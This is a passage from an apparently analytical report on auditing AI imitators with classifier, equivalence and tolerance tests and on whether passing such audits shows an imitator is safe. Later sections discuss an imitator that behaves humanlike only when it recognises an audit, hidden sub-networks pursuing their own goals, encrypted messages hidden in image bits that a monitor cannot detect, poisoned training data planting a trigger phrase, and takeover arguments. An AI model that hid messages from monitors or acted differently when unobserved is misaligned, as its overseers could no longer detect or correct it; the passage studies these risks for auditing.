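An extreme example shows how far the lower bound can fall below the distance. Suppose people walk through a virtual building and a program records their paths with unlimited precision, so no two people produce the same path. The imitator stores 100 million of these paths and replays one at random for each rollout. The auditor doesn't have the stored paths and compares 1,000 rollouts with new human paths.

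The total variation distance between the imitator and humans is 1, because the imitator's path is in the collection with probability 1 and a new person's path is in it with probability 0. A classifier with a copy of the collection could tell them apart without error by looking up each path.

The auditor can't do this. The chance that any recording appears twice among 1,000 rollouts is about

1,000² / (2 × 100,000,000) = 0.005.

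In the other 99.5% of cases, the rollouts are 1,000 different recordings of real people. Since the auditor doesn't know which paths the collection contains, the rollouts look exactly like 1,000 new human paths. Any test at α = 0.05 therefore has a power of at most about 0.055, regardless of the classifier or how many new human paths the auditor collects, and the weight of a pass is 1.005.

This argument resembles the one for the limit on detecting rare deviations, but here every rollout comes from outside the distribution of new human behaviour. A larger audit could detect the imitator without a classifier. About 18,000 rollouts have an 80% chance of containing an exact repeat, and a single repeat would prove that the rollouts came from the imitator, because people never produce one.

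This imitator isn't obviously bad. It gives a developer who needs 1,000 paths 1,000 real ones, but if the developer needs 10 billion, each path appears about 100 times, and a system trained on them may learn the quirks of particular recordings. A distance of 1 therefore doesn't always make an imitator useless, and low classifier accuracy doesn't always mean that the distance is small.

Rafi and colleagues describe a related hypothetical case in which each fake image is a real one with a tiny change. They argue that no classifier could do well on such data, even though the fakes are copies rather than new draws from the distribution. They consider it an open question how to distinguish this case from a faithful generator, and they set it aside because their classifiers nearly always found a difference.

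If the developer shares the imitator's training data, an auditor can look for copying directly. The auditor measures how similar each rollout is to the closest training conversation, then does the same for new human conversations. If the rollouts are much closer to the training data than the new human conversations are, the imitator is probably copying. The method needs a good measure of similarity.

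### A blind study with human judges

Researchers often treat a failure to tell simulated people from real ones as evidence that the simulation is valid. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) finds this practice among social scientists who use language models in place of survey participants. Some studies show raters pairs of human and simulated responses, and others ask them to guess who wrote a text.

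Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a study of this kind in *PersonaForge*. They built simulated users for AI agents, assistants that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each simulated user is a language model whose prompt describes an occupation, a personality, a level of technical skill, a body of knowledge, and background facts that the user reveals gradually.

The study used 64 transcripts, 16 from each of four sources: real sessions, the full system, a version with parts of the prompt removed, and a version that invented the user before the task. The full system works backwards from a real person's question to a plausible user. Lv and colleagues matched the number of turns across the sources, averaging about 6.2 user turns, and made the formatting uniform. Human annotators, who didn't know the sources, labelled the user in each transcript as real or AI.

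The annotators were right 51.6% of the time, with a p-value of 0.90. They judged 75% of the real transcripts to be human, compared with 72% from the full system, 66% from the reduced prompt and 62% from the invented users. Lv and colleagues conclude that annotators can't reliably distinguish their transcripts from real ones.

The reported accuracy appears to come from 64 judgments of 32 transcripts, the real ones and those from the full system, rather than from all 64 transcripts. The percentages fit two annotators who each judged every transcript, which gives 32 judgments per source. If so, 24 of the 32 judgments of real transcripts would have been "human", as would 23 of the 32 judgments of the full system's transcripts. That makes 24 + 9 = 33 correct judgments out of 64, or 51.6%, and a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.90. Pooling all four sources would give 56 correct out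 of 128, or 44%.

With 64 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the annotators' true accuracy runs from about 40% to 63%. If their true accuracy were 60%, a one-sided test at α = 0.05 would detect the difference from chance about 48% of the time, and the two-sided test that matches the reported p-value would detect it about 36% of the time. Even with the one-sided test, a failed detection is only about 1.8 times as likely if the annotators are at chance as it is if their true accuracy is 60%. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, the failed detection would raise the probability that the annotators are at chance to only about 65%.

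These calculations treat the judgments as independent. The two annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance (Fleiss' κ was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgments of the same transcript may be nearly independent. But two annotators are too few to represent human judges in general.

Lv and colleagues also treat the lower scores of the two weakened versions as direct evidence that the removed parts of the prompt make the users seem more real. With 32 judgments per source, even the largest gap, 75% versus 62%, isn't statistically significant. The study is too small to support that conclusion or to show that the full system matches real users.

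Matching the number of turns also removed a difference between the two populations. Of the 16,000 real sessions that Lv and colleagues analysed, 24% had only one user turn, compared with 4% of the conversations in their simulated training set. A classifier using only whether a session had more than one turn could reach 60% accuracy on these two collections. The difference may be deliberate, since Lv and colleagues wanted long conversations for training, but the blind study can't show whether the simulated users stop when real people would.

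Zhu and colleagues' discriminators did better than their human judges. A trained classifier might likewise do much better than 51.6% on the PersonaForge transcripts, but 32 transcripts are far too few to train one.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

In an ordinary audit, the null hypothesis is that the imitator and the humans don't differ, so a small or careless audit favours the imitator. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is instead that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin, so the auditor has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

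Suppose the auditor decides that a true accuracy between 45% and 55% is close enough to chance. The usual way to test for this is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test is of the hypothesis that the accuracy is 55% or more, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is 45% or less. The auditor declares equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected at level α, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary. At α = 0.05, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

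The lower limit matters for human judges, who may choose the machine more often than the person. A trained classifier's true accuracy is seldom well below one half unless information has leaked between the training and test data, so the auditor can usually test only the upper limit.

With 620 test conversations, an ordinary audit has an 80% chance of detecting an imitator when the classifier's true accuracy is 55%. The imitator passes if the measured accuracy is below about 53.3%. To reject the hypothesis that the true accuracy is 55% or more, the auditor needs a measured accuracy below about 51.7%. At a measured accuracy of 52.5%, the imitator therefore passes, but the auditor cannot rule out a true accuracy of 55% or more.

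Because its requirement is stricter, a success in the equivalence test is stronger evidence of closeness to humans than a pass in the ordinary audit. The equivalence test succeeds with probability 0.8 if the true accuracy is 50%, and with probability 0.05 if it is 55%. A success is therefore 16 times as likely at 50% as at 55%, compared with 4.75 times for a pass in the ordinary audit with the same data.

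In a very large audit, the test for a difference and the test for equivalence can both reject their null hypotheses. If a classifier gets 51.5% of 10,000 test conversations right, its accuracy is three standard errors above chance, with a 90% confidence interval from 50.7% to 52.3%. The imitator differs from humans, and this classifier's accuracy is within 5 points of chance.

#### Choosing a margin and paying for it

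The auditor has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because otherwise a poor result can pass if the margin is widened afterward. In the PersonaForge study, the 90% interval for accuracy runs from about 41% to 62%. This interval would support equivalence only with a margin of at least 12 points around 50%, which few readers would accept as close.

One possible margin is the accuracy with which the same procedure separates two groups of humans. The margin could also be based on the intended use, by finding out how much a simulated user can differ from people before an assistant trained with it gets noticeably worse.

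The table gives the number of test conversations needed for 80% power with the two-sided procedure at α = 0.05.

| Margin | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 52% | True accuracy 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 210 | 250 | 420 |
| 5 points | 850 | 1,700 | 15,300 |
| 3 points | 2,400 | 15,400 | Not possible |

The number of conversations an audit needs depends on the gap between the classifier's true accuracy and the margin. If an imitator is almost as detectable as the margin allows, showing that it is within the margin takes a very large sample. Developers who assume an accuracy of exactly 50% when planning an audit will usually collect too few conversations.

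A margin on accuracy is nearly useless for rare deviations, because even a 10% deviation rate raises the best possible accuracy only from 50% to 55%. For such deviations, the auditor should set the margin on the rate of flagged conversations. If a detector that never misses the behaviour flags none of 3,000 rollouts, the auditor can reject a rate of one in 1,000 or more at the 5% level, but only for the behaviour that the detector recognises.

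#### An equivalence test with simulated students

Few studies of imitators report an equivalence test. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a system that simulates students learning to program. Language models usually solve beginners' exercises too easily, so the system uses a statistical model of real students' activity to decide when the simulated student plans, writes code or debugs. It also blocks certain concepts so that the simulated student keeps making the same mistakes.

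In a human Turing test with 71 participants, judges told real students from simulated ones with 52.8% accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report a d′ of 0.15, which means the judges' average impressions of real and simulated students differed by 0.15 standard deviations. This is consistent with the accuracy, since an unbiased judge with that d′ would be right 53% of the time. The equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.038, and Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was statistically equivalent to chance.

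Rejecting a difference as large as a chosen margin is better evidence of closeness than a p-value of 0.90 from an ordinary test, because a small sample makes that rejection harder to obtain. The strength of the evidence depends on the margin, since a test on the same data might reject a difference of 10 points but not one of 5.

The small number of students also limits the conclusion. The human recordings in the Turing test came from a pilot study with 13 recorded sessions, and having 71 participants judge them doesn't make the sample of students any larger. The result may hold for other judges, but recordings from a different class could be easier or harder to tell from BEAGLE's.

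Wang and colleagues also compared how often real and simulated students engaged in each kind of activity. On one programming task, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match, was 0.31 for BEAGLE and 0.53 for the best of the other methods. The figures for real students came from only 23 sessions, so sampling noise may account for part of the 0.31. If the rest reflects a true difference, a classifier that counted activities could detect it even though the human judges missed it.

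### Tolerance testing

A large enough ordinary audit has the opposite problem, because it rejects almost every imitator. Chen and Lei's tolerance test addresses this by replacing the null hypothesis of no difference with the hypothesis that the difference, measured as the best possible AUC minus one half, is below a tolerance δ. The test rejects when the classifier's measured AUC exceeds ½ + δ by more than sampling error can explain.

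The null hypothesis here is that the two distributions differ by at most δ, so this isn't an equivalence test, despite the similar wording. A rejection shows that they differ by more than δ. A failure to reject shows only that the auditor couldn't demonstrate a difference that large. As in an ordinary audit, a small sample or a bad classifier makes a failure to reject more likely.

Chen and Lei recommend reporting the smallest δ that the test doesn't reject, which is a 95% lower confidence bound on the difference. They computed it for three models that label pictures of clothing:

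| Model | Accuracy at labelling | Lower bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.021 |

Chen and Lei interpret a smaller bound as a sign that the model is closer to the true distribution. That is reasonable if the classifier is equally good at finding each model's faults, but a lower bound can also be small because the classifier missed some of them. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, both as one of the three models and as the classifier that tested all of them. The classifier may be least able to find faults in a model of its own kind. Repeating the test with a classifier of a different design would show whether the ranking holds.

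In their simulations, when only 5 of 200 measurements carried any signal, a classifier designed to pick out a few relevant measurements had much more power than two others with the same 1,000 observations. The less suitable classifiers would have given lower bounds that made the same model look better.

#### The price of tolerance

A failed detection would support closeness if the test had high power against every distribution far from the human one. Statisticians have calculated how much data this guarantee requires when there are k possible outcomes and nothing else is known about the two distributions.

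If a test must accept exact copies and reject imitators beyond a fixed distance from humans, the data it needs grows roughly as k^(2/3), where k is the number of possible outcomes. But an imitator is never an exact copy, and such a test may reject one that is very close. A tolerant test must accept any imitator within a small distance of humans and reject any beyond a larger distance. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determined how much more data this takes, up to a logarithmic factor.

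Their measure of distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. Let ε₁ be the distance that the test has to accept and ε₂ the distance that it has to reject. The extra data grows with k times the larger of ρ and ρ², where

ρ = ε₁ / ε₂².

Canonne and colleagues found it surprising that the cost depends on this quantity and not on the simple ratio ε₁/ε₂.

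For example, suppose there are a million possible outcomes and the test must reject total variation distances of 0.25 or more, so ε₂ = 0.5. Ignoring constant factors, the test needs about 25,000 samples if it only has to accept exact copies. If it must also accept every distance up to 0.125, then ε₁ = 0.25 and ρ = 1, and it needs between about 72,000 and a million more samples. Even accepting distances only up to 0.003 adds between about 1,700 and 24,000 samples, which could nearly double the 25,000 needed for exact copies.

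Conversations have far more than a million possible outcomes. There are 10³⁰ sequences of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and even the less demanding test would take around 10²⁰ samples. So an auditor who makes no assumptions can't get a guarantee from any realistic number of conversations.

These figures are for the worst case, in which knowing the probability of one outcome doesn't help estimate the others. A classifier needs much less data because it assumes some regularity, such as that conversations with similar wording have similar probabilities. If the imitator's deviations break that regularity, as they do when it replays recordings, the classifier misses them.

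### Equivalence for one classifier

An equivalence test supports a claim about the accuracy of a particular classifier or group of judges. It doesn't limit the total variation distance, because another classifier might do much better. On CaloFlow's simulated particle showers, one network had an AUC of at most 0.519 and another reached 0.958. With 40,000 test showers, the weaker network would easily have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05.

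More data doesn't solve this problem. It narrows the confidence interval around the weak network's accuracy, which makes the equivalence result look more convincing, but the distance between the imitator and humans stays the same.

Rafi and colleagues suggest training a family of classifiers and using the largest difference that any of them finds. An auditor could require equivalence for every classifier in the family. If the imitator passes, the auditor can conclude that none of these designs, trained on this much data, can separate it from humans by more than the margin. This claim is much stronger than equivalence for one network, but it still applies only to the classifiers in the family.

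The result also applies only to the task tested. Hullman and colleagues argue that evidence of closeness in one setting can't guarantee that a simulation is free of systematic bias in another. They cite a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who checked only the effects that were significant in people would have concluded that the models were good substitutes for participants.

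### Planting deviations to measure sensitivity

An auditor can measure an audit's power by testing it on a deviation of known kind and frequency. Rafi and colleagues did a simple version of this by using slightly altered digits as a control, but that control tests whether the audit detects subtle differences, not rare ones.

For a simulated user, the auditor can vary how often the fault occurs:

1. The auditor chooses a fault, such as the user answering its own question, and a rate, such as 1%.
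2. The auditor generates two new sets of rollouts, each as large as the sets in the real audit, and replaces 1% of the conversations in one set with faulty ones.
3. The auditor trains a fresh classifier to tell the two sets apart and runs the whole audit, including the choice of cutoff and the calculation of the p-value.
4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of runs that detect a difference is an estimate of the power.
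5. The auditor repeats everything at other rates to find the lowest one that the audit detects reliably.

Using rollouts for both sets saves the scarce human conversations, but it makes the planted fault the only difference between the sets. In the real audit, the classifier may learn small differences in length or punctuation and never learn the rare fault. To check for this, the auditor can also plant faults in the real audit's rollouts and see whether the classifier gives those conversations unusually high scores.

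The weight of a pass can be calculated from the estimated power. If the audit detects the fault in 40 of 50 runs, the estimated power is 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.89, so the weight of a pass against that fault is between 2.9 and 8.4. If it detects the fault in all 50 runs, the power is at least 0.94 with 95% confidence, and the weight is at least 16.

An auditor can also plant a fault to find mistakes in the audit's design before looking at the real test data. For example, a planted fault would show that a cutoff of 0.5 hides rare deviations, as that cutoff did in Michel and Näf's experiment.

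The measured power depends strongly on the choice of fault. A simulated user that inserts the same odd phrase every time is easy to catch, and high power against it is little evidence of power against a subtle change in how the user expresses doubt. For more realistic faults, the auditor can mix a small share of rollouts from an earlier version of the imitator into a set of human conversations. Michel and Näf show that the distance between such a mixture and the human distribution is the share multiplied by the distance between the old version and humans. If the old version is almost perfectly detectable, a mixture with 2% of its rollouts is at a distance of almost 0.02.

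Someone other than the auditor should choose some of the faults and keep them secret until the audit is over. Otherwise the auditor may, even without meaning to, design a classifier that finds exactly those faults.

Faults planted to test an audit are probably easier to find than the ones that remain in a trained imitator. Adversarial training removes the deviations that a discriminator can detect, so the remaining ones tend to be hard for similar networks to detect. An audit that detects 95% of planted faults may detect a much smaller share of the remaining ones, and the auditor has no sample of those to test it on.

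## Whether an undetected imitator can be trusted

Some developers want an imitator to match humans because they expect a faithful copy to be safe. If people rarely do harm in a job and the imitator behaves as they do, it should rarely do harm either. A classifier's failure to tell the imitator from humans would then be evidence of good behaviour as well as of a close copy.

Suppose a company trains an imitator on its customer-service staff's chats and plans to let it answer customers. The safety argument has four premises:

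1. The staff behave acceptably in the situations that the imitator will meet.
2. If the imitator behaved unacceptably, its behaviour would be distinguishable from the staff's.
3. If its behaviour were distinguishable, the audit's classifier would find the difference.
4. The situations in the audit cover those that the imitator will meet in use.

If all four hold and the classifier finds no difference, the imitator will behave acceptably in use.

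The argument also appears in debates about much larger harms. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor copy and easy to tell from a person, while an advanced learner will probably copy people well. Cohen and Hutter rely on how well such systems will learn, not on an audit, whereas an auditor needs the argument to hold for a particular imitator and classifier.

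### Whether the humans behave acceptably

A perfect copy has the faults of the people it copies. If staff insult a customer in one of every 1,000 conversations, a perfect copy that handles a million conversations will insult about 1,000 customers.

The company can choose whom to copy, and the choice matters. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for AI alignment, suggest that a system could safely aim to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. They note that people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral.

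Another option is to remove the bad conversations before training, but the auditor then has to remove them from the human test sample as well. Otherwise, even a perfect copy of the filtered conversations would fail the audit because it lacks the bad ones. If the filter removes 10% of conversations, the remaining ones are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the full set, so a classifier could tell the copy from the unfiltered human conversations with up to 55% accuracy.

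A comment on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people who behave well in ordinary situations may not do so in extreme ones, and that the same may be true of their imitations. Another comment, on a forum post that shares the title of Cohen and Hutter's paper, *imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, objects that nobody has data on what a person would do with total power over everyone else. The commenter expects that some people would use it to rule, but still thinks imitation learning is likely to be safe, only because it probably won't give a system such power.

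The objection is weak for customer service, where the company has thousands of examples of what staff do. It is much stronger for uses that give the imitator more access, speed or authority than the people in its demonstrations had, because there we can only guess what the human would do.

### Whether unacceptable behaviour would stand out

Any harm that someone can recognise in a conversation is also a classifier. Suppose a program checks each conversation for insults and labels those that contain one "simulated". If the imitator insults people at rate q and the staff do so at rate h, the program's advantage on balanced data is half of q − h. So if no classifier that anyone could run has an accuracy above ½ + a, then

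q ≤ h + 2a.

This covers every kind of harm that a feasible check could recognise, including kinds the auditor never thought of. It is the best reason to care whether an imitator is humanlike when the real concern is safety.

The bound is weak for rare harms, though. If the staff insult one customer in 1,000 and no classifier can exceed 51% accuracy, the imitator's rate could still be as high as 2.1%, or 21,000 insults in a million conversations instead of 1,000. If the auditor can name a harm in advance, counting it directly with a detector takes far less effort. Comparison with humans is useful for harms that nobody has written a detector for.

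#### Harm spread over many episodes

An imitator can also do harm without any single rollout looking odd. Suppose 1,000 traders each sell a particular stock on half of all days, independently. On a typical day, between about 470 and 530 of them sell. A bank replaces them with 1,000 copies of an imitator that also sells on half of all days, but the copies share a source of random numbers, so each day either all of them sell or none do. Each copy has exactly the human distribution. An audit that treats one trader's day as one observation, and samples copies on different days, can't detect the difference, even though the market might crash on a day when every copy sells.

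*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a forum post, tries to extend the safety argument to a whole society. It assumes that every person has a machine copy that no detector can statistically distinguish from the original, where a detector is any combination of people and machines using at most 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The argument then replaces the people who run the world with their copies, one at a time. If a replacement detectably changed the outcome, the rest of the world would be a detector that had distinguished the copy from the person, contradicting the assumption.

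However, changes too small to detect can add up. If copies replaced 100 people and each replacement raised the probability of a war by half a percentage point, the probability would rise by 50 points in total. To detect one such step when the probability is near one half, an observer would need to run the world about 124,000 times with the person and as many times with the copy.

A commenter on the post objects that copies might behave well individually but produce unexpected results together, like grains of sand that suddenly slide. The post's author replies that piles from the same well-mixed sand will vary in the same way. The reply is right if the copies depend on each other only as people do, but the traders show how that condition can fail.

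Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on AI risk, describes a similar gap in testing simulated brains. A test might pass every small group of neurons and still miss slight errors that together give the simulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia. The auditor can reduce the problem by testing the largest unit that matters, such as a day of trading by all 1,000 copies, but each unit is then only one observation.

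### Whether the classifier would notice

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (January 2019), David Krueger argued that because people make decisions partly by planning, a flexible system that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and its version may pursue goals that people don't share. For example, people plan only so far ahead, while the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger was quite unsure how serious this is, and he allowed that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless.

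A respondent under the post answered him with a version of the safety argument. If the person being imitated would never seize control of the AI laboratory by force, even a simple discriminator would detect an imitator that tried. The respondent admitted that subtler ways of taking control would be harder to catch. For those, the discriminator may need access to the imitator's internal states to detect a harmful plan before the imitator acts on it. The respondent argued that detecting the plan should be no harder than devising it if the discriminator is at least as capable as the imitator.

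Krueger answered that an idealised discriminator might be worth studying but that he didn't expect one to exist by any deadline. He was concerned with practical problems in systems that people might build over the coming decades.

Classifier audits so far support Krueger on this point. Even on particle showers, which are simpler than plans, the result for CaloFlow depended heavily on which network the auditor used.

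Access to internal states also changes the task. A classifier that sees a neural network's activations can always identify the imitator, because the human has none. The auditor would instead have to determine whether the activations contain a harmful plan, and a sample of human behaviour provides no labelled examples for that.

#### Differences that no feasible classifier can find

Cryptography shows that a difference can be enormous and still be out of reach. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Take a seed of 256 bits and an output of 10,000 bits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. A truly random string is almost never one of them. The total variation distance between the two sources is therefore at least

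1 − 2²⁵⁶ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 2⁻⁹⁷⁴⁴,

which is almost exactly 1. A classifier with unlimited time could try every seed and be right nearly every time.

Nobody knows a feasible way to tell a good pseudorandom generator's output from true randomness much better than by guessing. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so a search limited to 10³⁰ operations could try at most one seed in 10⁴⁷. Cryptographers call two distributions computationally indistinguishable if no feasible algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. They believe good generators' output is indistinguishable from true randomness in this sense, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

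More data wouldn't help either. An auditor can detect an imitator that replays recordings once it repeats one, but a seed is unlikely to repeat until the auditor has seen more than 10³⁸ outputs.

For most purposes this difference is harmless. If a casino shuffled its cards with pseudorandom bits, a player who didn't know the seed would win no more than with a true shuffle, because a strategy that won more would be a feasible classifier, but a player who knew the seed would know every card. The bound q ≤ h + 2a therefore protects people only if the classifiers it covers have all the information that anyone affected has.

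Taylor et al. describe a case where the auditor lacks that information. One system draws pictures of cats, and a second has to check that the first isn't sending messages to a third. The lowest-order bits of a picture, which barely affect how it looks, should be random. The first system knows the third's public key, so it can encrypt a message and write it into those bits. Without the private key, the second system has no effective way to tell the message from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the first. The reply to Krueger relied on the assumption that noticing a harmful plan is no harder than making it, and that assumption fails here.

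#### What would push an imitator towards such behaviour

Taylor et al. credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. He explained that someone changing a distribution has to choose only one meaningful change, while someone checking it has to consider all of them. He added that this doesn't seem to matter for a system that only imitates, since nothing rewards it for making a hidden change. A developer who wants successful behaviour can have the system imitate successful humans, without a separate reward for success. But Christiano thought harmful behaviour that training neither rewards nor penalises could still be a problem.

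So the auditor should ask what else the imitator's training rewarded. Gul and colleagues rewarded UserLM-2.0 for more than naturalness. Such a system gains by departing from human behaviour wherever this helps with the other goals and the discriminator doesn't detect it. Adversarial training on naturalness alone also creates pressure to depart from human behaviour, because it rewards whatever misleads the current discriminator. This pressure has already produced conspicuous faults, such as overlong messages, which a fresh classifier can easily find. No audit described so far has found an imitator that hides messages with cryptography, and it would be surprising if one learned to do so by accident from human conversations.

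Krueger argues that the pressure comes from simplicity, because learning tends to favour simple rules and "achieve the goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve the goal as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to explain all of its data, and that a rule under which people always act like people is simpler than one under which they act like people in most contexts but plan perfectly in a few. They add that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success.

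Their answer is convincing for a system that learns only to predict human actions. It applies less directly to adversarial imitation, where the system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible much more dangerous than imitators. An adversarial imitator falls between the two because it learns from a reward, but the reward is for acting like a human.

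### Whether the audit covers the contexts of use

The classifier compares behaviour only in contexts the auditor chose, but the safety argument depends on the result holding everywhere else the imitator works. A violent takeover, for example, would be easy to recognise, but an audit can count it only if it happens during the audit.

Suppose the audit has shown that the customer-service imitator behaves unacceptably in at most 0.1% of conversations, but 2% of real conversations are of a kind the audit never included. If the imitator misbehaved in all of those, its overall rate would be about 2.1%, and the audit results would have been the same.

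Misbehavior can also become more frequent if contexts that the audit did include become more common. Suppose the imitator misbehaves in 10% of conversations with customers who want to close their accounts, and never otherwise. If such conversations make up 1% of the audit, the overall rate is 0.1%. If the company raises its prices and they come to make up 30% of all conversations, the rate rises to 3%.

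An auditor can test for this by leaving some kinds of context out of the imitator's training and then auditing it in those contexts. Meshi and colleagues recorded shopping conversations with a deliberately unhelpful recommender, which suit this test because they show what people do when the other party behaves unusually. But the test only covers unusual contexts that someone has thought of and recorded people in.

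Some contexts are practically impossible to find by sampling. An attacker who can add doctored conversations to the training data might teach the imitator to misbehave whenever a message contains a particular eight-word phrase. No ordinary customer would type that phrase, so neither the demonstrations nor the rollouts would contain it.

#### An imitator that recognises the audit

A commenter on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* compares the problem to hiring a bank teller. Honest applicants and skilled con artists both pass a test of honesty, so the bank learns little from the result about which one it has hired. A con artist may then start work and steal everything within reach. An imitator that could tell an audit from real use might likewise behave like a person only during the audit.

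The author answers that an imitator that misbehaves only when unobserved was never indistinguishable from a human, because indistinguishability has to hold in all circumstances, observed or not. This follows from the definition, but no audit can establish indistinguishability in that sense, since every audit uses a finite sample of observed behaviour. Such an imitator passes as often as a faithful one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart.

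The evidence on this possibility has to come from how the imitator learned. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, who suggest that a network might develop a part with goals of its own. That part would imitate people during training so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goals once in use. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that imitation learning would produce this:

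- The hidden part gains nothing in training from a model of a lasting outside world that its choices affect. It needs to understand only the short computation that produces the next prediction.
- The network must also contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the hidden part does nothing useful except approve those predictions. A constant "yes" would do that just as well, so training should wear the hidden part away.

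They put less weight on the second reason when the two parts share parameters, and they admit it isn't conclusive. Both reasons concern supervised learning of human actions. If a company keeps training its imitator after the audit, for example on customer ratings, neither the reasons nor the audit covers the new version.

#### Asking a person when unsure

Another approach is for the imitator to ask for help in unfamiliar contexts. In *fully general online imitation learning*, the imitator underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. If its underestimates are 0.7 for "issue a refund" and 0.1 for "decline", it asks with probability 0.2. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is provably bounded. The requests for help quickly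 become rarer as the imitator learns.

This guarantee needs no classifier and no separate audit of new contexts, because the demonstrator is still available when the imitator meets them. But the exact method takes far too much computation for large systems, so a practical version must approximate it, and an auditor would have to check the approximation. The method also keeps a human on call, which a company may have been trying to avoid.

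### Differences that do no harm

The safety argument is that if a classifier can't detect an imitator, the imitator will behave well. Detection doesn't show that it will behave badly, because classifiers also pick up irrelevant differences. Yudkowsky feared that an equally intelligent adversary might always find some difference between a simulation and the original. The test would then reject good and bad simulations alike and couldn't help anyone choose between them. He thought this problem could probably be fixed, though perhaps not easily.

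For some tasks, a system has to differ from humans to do the work at all. Taylor et al. point out that to imitate an engineer who is designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. A system that designed the engine in its own way would fail the audit immediately. The failure would show that the system is a poor copy of the engineer, but not whether the engine is safe.

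Humanlike behaviour can also be unacceptable. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) defines a machine as behaviourally aligned if it behaves indistinguishably from a human. Moral behaviour is only part of human behaviour, so earlier researchers proposed a Moral Turing Test, which applies the same standard to that part alone. A machine that matches people in everything also matches their cruelty and dishonesty. If 2% of staff conversations contain something unacceptable, an imitator that perfectly copies only the other 98% is at a distance of 0.02 from the staff, and a large enough audit will reject it because it behaves better than they do.

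Whether a departure from human behaviour counts against the imitator depends on its job. A company would be glad to have a customer-service agent that never insults anyone, but a simulated user that never gets angry is a worse tool for training an assistant. Before the audit, the auditor can list the departures that the job permits, and reviewers can then use that list when they read the rollouts that the classifier flags. The reviewers still can't judge differences that the classifier missed.

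Human institutions can be a poor standard, as individuals can. Another commenter on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* objects that human organisations already suffer from dictatorship, corruption and pointless projects, so a government of perfect copies would have the same faults. The author replies that it would at least do no worse than the government people would have had without AI, and considers this a strong result compared with the alternatives. This depends on the copies doing the same work under the same limits. Human officials tire, resign, refuse orders and eventually die, but a copy that matches an official's decisions in every audited conversation may still hold office for 200 years.
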